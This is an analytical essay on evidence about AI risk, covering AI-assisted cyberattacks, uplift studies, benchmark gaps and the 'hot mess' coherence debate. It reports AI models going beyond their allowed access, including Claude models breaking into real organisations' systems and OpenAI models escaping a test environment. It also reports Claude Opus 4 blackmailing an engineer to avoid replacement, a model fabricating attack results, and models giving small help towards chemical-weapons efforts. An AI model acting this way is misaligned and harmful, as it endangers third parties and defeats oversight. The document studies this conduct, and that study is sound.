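More capable models did more serious damage in tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models that were meant to attack practice targets gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the practice environment connected to the internet.

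The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that the instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The models also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, because testers wanted to measure their full abilities. Human mistakes therefore gave the models an internet connection, the false belief that nothing was real and the order to attack something.

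A later search found a fourth break-in, from January 2026, described in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unusable. It tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the software provided no way to quit. It then looked for another way to finish, found a machine belonging to a real organisation, took control of it and viewed one person's private information. The model mentioned that the machine might belong to an uninvolved third party in only 1% of the reasoning blocks it wrote during the attack.

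Anthropic attributes this behavior to "recklessness" and "biased reasoning", roughly meaning that the models too readily accepted whatever explanation let them continue. It doesn't look like hatred or a wish for power. Malicious agents, as defined here, include those that accept harm to others in pursuit of their goals. A model that hardly considers the harm is a borderline case, though the harm to its victims is the same.

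Haiku left a tip on a police website, while the stronger models took over other people's computers. This contrast suggests that ability matters a great deal once a system has access, though the comparison is unfair to the stronger models because the testers had asked them to break into something and had asked Haiku only to try out web pages.

An OpenAI case is harder to explain by human carelessness. Anthropic mentions that on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The Pulse of NH also reports an allegation that an OpenAI agent entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without permission during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI has called this a serious incident but rejects a lawsuit about it. The models that escaped were good enough at hacking to get out without anyone leaving them a way through, so accounts of AI risk can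 no longer assume that only people grant access. Still, OpenAI had given those models computers, tools and a hacking task, and they didn't gain lasting control of anything by escaping.

### Skill lent to criminals and spies

Some people use AI to do harm on purpose. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health services and government bodies, and then threaten to publish it. Claude did much of the technical work and helped set the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. The same report described North Korean workers who held programming jobs at foreign companies but couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English without AI.

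In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The group used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to target about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each attack. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, which hindered the attackers because they had to check what it reported.

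The model gave the extortionist the skill and labour of a team, so one person could attack many victims in a short time. The spies presumably had skilled colleagues already, and AI mainly saved them time. In both cases people supplied the malice, chose the targets and stood to collect the money or the secrets. This resembles the division of labour in a terrorist group, with software doing jobs that used to require recruits.

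Case reports can't establish how much AI helped these attackers, because nobody knows what they would have done without it. Anthropic also sees only the attackers it catches using its own models. A better method is an "uplift" study. In a harmless example from Anthropic, two teams of its staff had to program a robot dog, and only one team, chosen at random, could use Claude. Because the choice was random, the difference between their results is an estimate of how much the AI helped. The team with Claude finished more of the tasks and worked faster, but a comparison of two small teams is only a demonstration.

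Researchers have run such trials on dangerous subjects too, usually with written plans or harmless materials. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. Those with ordinary internet access averaged 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. The ratio, about 2.5, was just below Anthropic's threshold for its stricter safety rules, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*. The company applied those rules anyway.

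Turning a good plan into a weapon is hard, as Aum Shinrikyo found. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested whether AI helps novices with practical work by asking 153 of them to carry out biology tasks in a laboratory. Four of the 77 who could use AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their data were compatible with anything from a modest drop to success being about 2.6 times as likely.

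The two trials don't contradict each other, because they measured different things. Together they suggest that 2025 models helped much more with planning than with hands-on work. The laboratory trial is the better guide to whether a novice could do serious harm, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. It also tested models that are now more than a year old.

More than 100 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make weapons. It also finds that criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in cyberattacks, but leaves open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

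Safeguards are one reason a model's abilities aren't available to everyone who wants them, but they are imperfect. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports tests from February 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 operated a computer for a user. In some cases, the models knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes.

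AI can increasingly do computer work itself, rather than only help a novice do it. When Anthropic repeated its robot-dog test with a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, the model working alone was at least as successful as either human team. It wrote 1,045 lines of code, compared with 10,309 for the team that had used AI. A malicious person with access to such a system may need no technical skill for some digital tasks, although laboratory work still requires someone to do it by hand.

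### Top benchmark scores and ordinary work

If ability on tests translated directly into results, the models with the highest scores should already do most office jobs well. The research organisation Epoch AI tested this by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the relevant background and use ordinary tools, as an employee would, and staff graded the results by the standards they apply to people.

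*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in the first round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Six newer models took the test in November, and none met the standard for employees on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stay with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

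Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have roughly equal top scores on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Yet on Epoch's own work, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. The index barely reflects that gap, partly because a single number hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier Astra scored 170 in mathematics, ahead of Fable 5.1, but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167.

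Hong and colleagues give further reasons why benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. Test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, they often set the difficulty by what older models could do, and companies sometimes train their models for the test. These problems don't mean that the models lack ability, since the same generation of systems has proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove.

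The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but very unwise. It solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* is more positive about a rival model, Fable 5.2. Asked to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year, the model considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sellers, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Even if the newsletter is good, customers may not buy it.

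Performance on Epoch's tasks is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a system is. An employer needs reliable work, while a criminal who attacks many victims can profit if a few attacks succeed. A system that fails a third of its assignments would be too unreliable for research but could still be effective at extortion. A plot to take power, however, is more like Epoch's tasks than like proving a theorem. The plotter has no known answer to check the plan against and must notice which facts matter, and one bad first attempt can ruin the whole plot.

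AI agents are unreliable even at everyday tasks. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test in which agents deal with emails, calendars, receipts and phishing messages. Researchers ran each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, but it succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each run would succeed in all three 42% of the time, if its failures were independent. Mistakes also accumulate over a long plan. Under the same assumption, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 50-step plan without an error about once in 13 attempts. It may do much better if it can notice and undo its errors, though this is harder when carrying out a conspiracy than when editing a spreadsheet.

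The software around a model also affected how often it succeeded. Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded in 56% of attempts in one software environment and 38% in another. Tools are a resource, and here changing them made about as much difference as changing the model might have.

### Steady goals and the "hot mess"

An agent can also fail to use its ability because it doesn't pursue one goal steadily. Researchers call this steadiness coherence, and it matters in takeover scenarios because the machine in them works towards the same goal for months or years. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then at Google, questioned whether more intelligent systems would be more coherent. He argued that people are the cleverest animals, yet they constantly change their minds and sabotage their own plans. He called his alternative the "hot mess" theory.

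He tested it by surveying 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed 60 entities: AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and organisations. One group then ranked all 60 by intelligence and a separate group ranked them by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

The survey measured impressions, and Sohl-Dickstein points out that people may find a clever creature's behaviour inconsistent only because they don't understand its plans. The scientists also disagreed widely about coherence, though they mostly agreed about intelligence. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the arguments reasonable but too weak to support their conclusion.

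Even if the pattern is real, a less coherent agent can be more effective. Large companies, for example, are both messier and more powerful than small ones. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that effectiveness is roughly total capability multiplied by the share of it that the agent uses coherently. If capability doubles from 1 to 2 while that share falls from 80% to 50%, effectiveness rises from 0.8 to 1.

Sohl-Dickstein later joined Anthropic and helped to test the idea on AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times and divided their errors into two parts:

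error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a model should set a thermostat to 20 degrees. If it always chooses 23, its error is 9 (3 squared), all from bias, so its incoherence is 0%. If it chooses 17 half the time and 23 the other half, its error is still 9, but its average is correct, so all the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 100%. The consistent mistake might come from a wrong goal, while the scattered mistakes look more like accidents.

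Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the open Qwen3 family, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and attitudes to AI safety. In every setting, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. The half with longer reasoning was more incoherent but about as accurate.

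The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of every kind. Their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and slightly more scattered on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As those models grew, bias (systematic error) fell faster than variance (scatter), so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to approach it steadily.

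Averaging 32 answers from one OpenAI model cut the variance to about a thirty-second of its original size, as theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is rarely practical for actions in the world, which an agent often can't undo. But copies of an AI could vote before acting, so scattered errors would hinder a plot by many copies less than one by a single system.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would be a reason to worry less about AI takeover, but not about accidents.

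*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a February 2026 post by the LessWrong writer RobertM, disputes this conclusion. Its best objection is that the definition of incoherence ignores the size of the error. A thermostat model that wavers between 19.9 and 20.1 degrees has an incoherence of 100% too, although its error is tiny. By the same measure, an extremely competent system that almost always achieved its goals could count as a hot mess because of a few random slips. RobertM also argues that most of the experiments found coherence unchanged or higher in larger models, and that a small model's consistent errors may come from a lack of ability instead of a wrong goal.

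In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency across repeated answers, and that an accompanying blog post, since revised, had exaggerated the implications. The researcher defended the paper's measurements, saying that the link with length was extremely robust and that greater size didn't reliably make errors more systematic. The researcher added that scattered misbehaviour would be safer than consistent misbehaviour, because copies of a model would be less likely to pursue the same wrong goal.

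Others dispute the meaning of even the robust result. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* says that the experiments are also consistent with other conclusions, and *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that "incoherence" combines failures with different causes and remedies. The measurements on length are convincing, but they mostly concern exam questions and programming tasks with known answers. A model that gives several different wrong answers to a physics question may still pursue its goals quite consistently.

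At least one well-known failure was very consistent. The Decoder describes a fictional test in which Claude Opus 4 learned from emails that a newer model might replace it, and in 84% of runs it threatened to reveal private information about the engineer in charge. If blackmail counts as 1 and restraint as 0, the squared bias is 0.84 × 0.84, or 0.71, and the variance is 0.84 × 0.16, or 0.13, so only 16% of the error is incoherent. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the result is a poor estimate of how models usually behave, but this is the kind of situation that matters most in takeover scenarios.

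Hägele and colleagues also make an exception for badly chosen training goals. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more reliably, and bias will come to dominate. The persistence described in Anthropic's October report may be an example, since training that rewards finished tasks could teach a model to get past obstacles.

### Applying this evidence to stronger systems

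The evidence from current systems is strongest on access. The false tip, the submitted forms and the accidental break-ins all began with a connection or permission that somebody had given carelessly, and removing that access would have prevented them. The same access would let a more capable model do everything Haiku did and more, so removing it would still matter. It is less certain that this would be enough, since OpenAI's models have already broken out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

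The gap between test scores and useful work is a weaker basis for prediction because it is changing. Fable 5.1 averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks in October, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November. Small differences in grading may explain some of that rise, but AI's clumsiness may still not protect people for long. The coherence experiments are even older. They used models from 2025, and companies are working hard to make later models finish long tasks.

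The absence of malice in the accidents is little evidence of whether stronger systems would be malicious. The models in the security tests were doing what their testers had asked, so the tests didn't show what the models would have done with goals of their own. The blackmail test did give a model a reason to protect itself, but in a fictional scenario written by researchers.

A more informative experiment would vary ability and access separately. Researchers could build a sealed copy of a company's network, give models of very different ability the same task and the same limited access, and record how far each one got. They could then repeat the test with wider access. If weak models with wide access did most of the damage, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to restrict what AI systems can reach. If the strongest models could reach the whole network from almost any starting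 point, restricting access would delay them but could not be the main defence.
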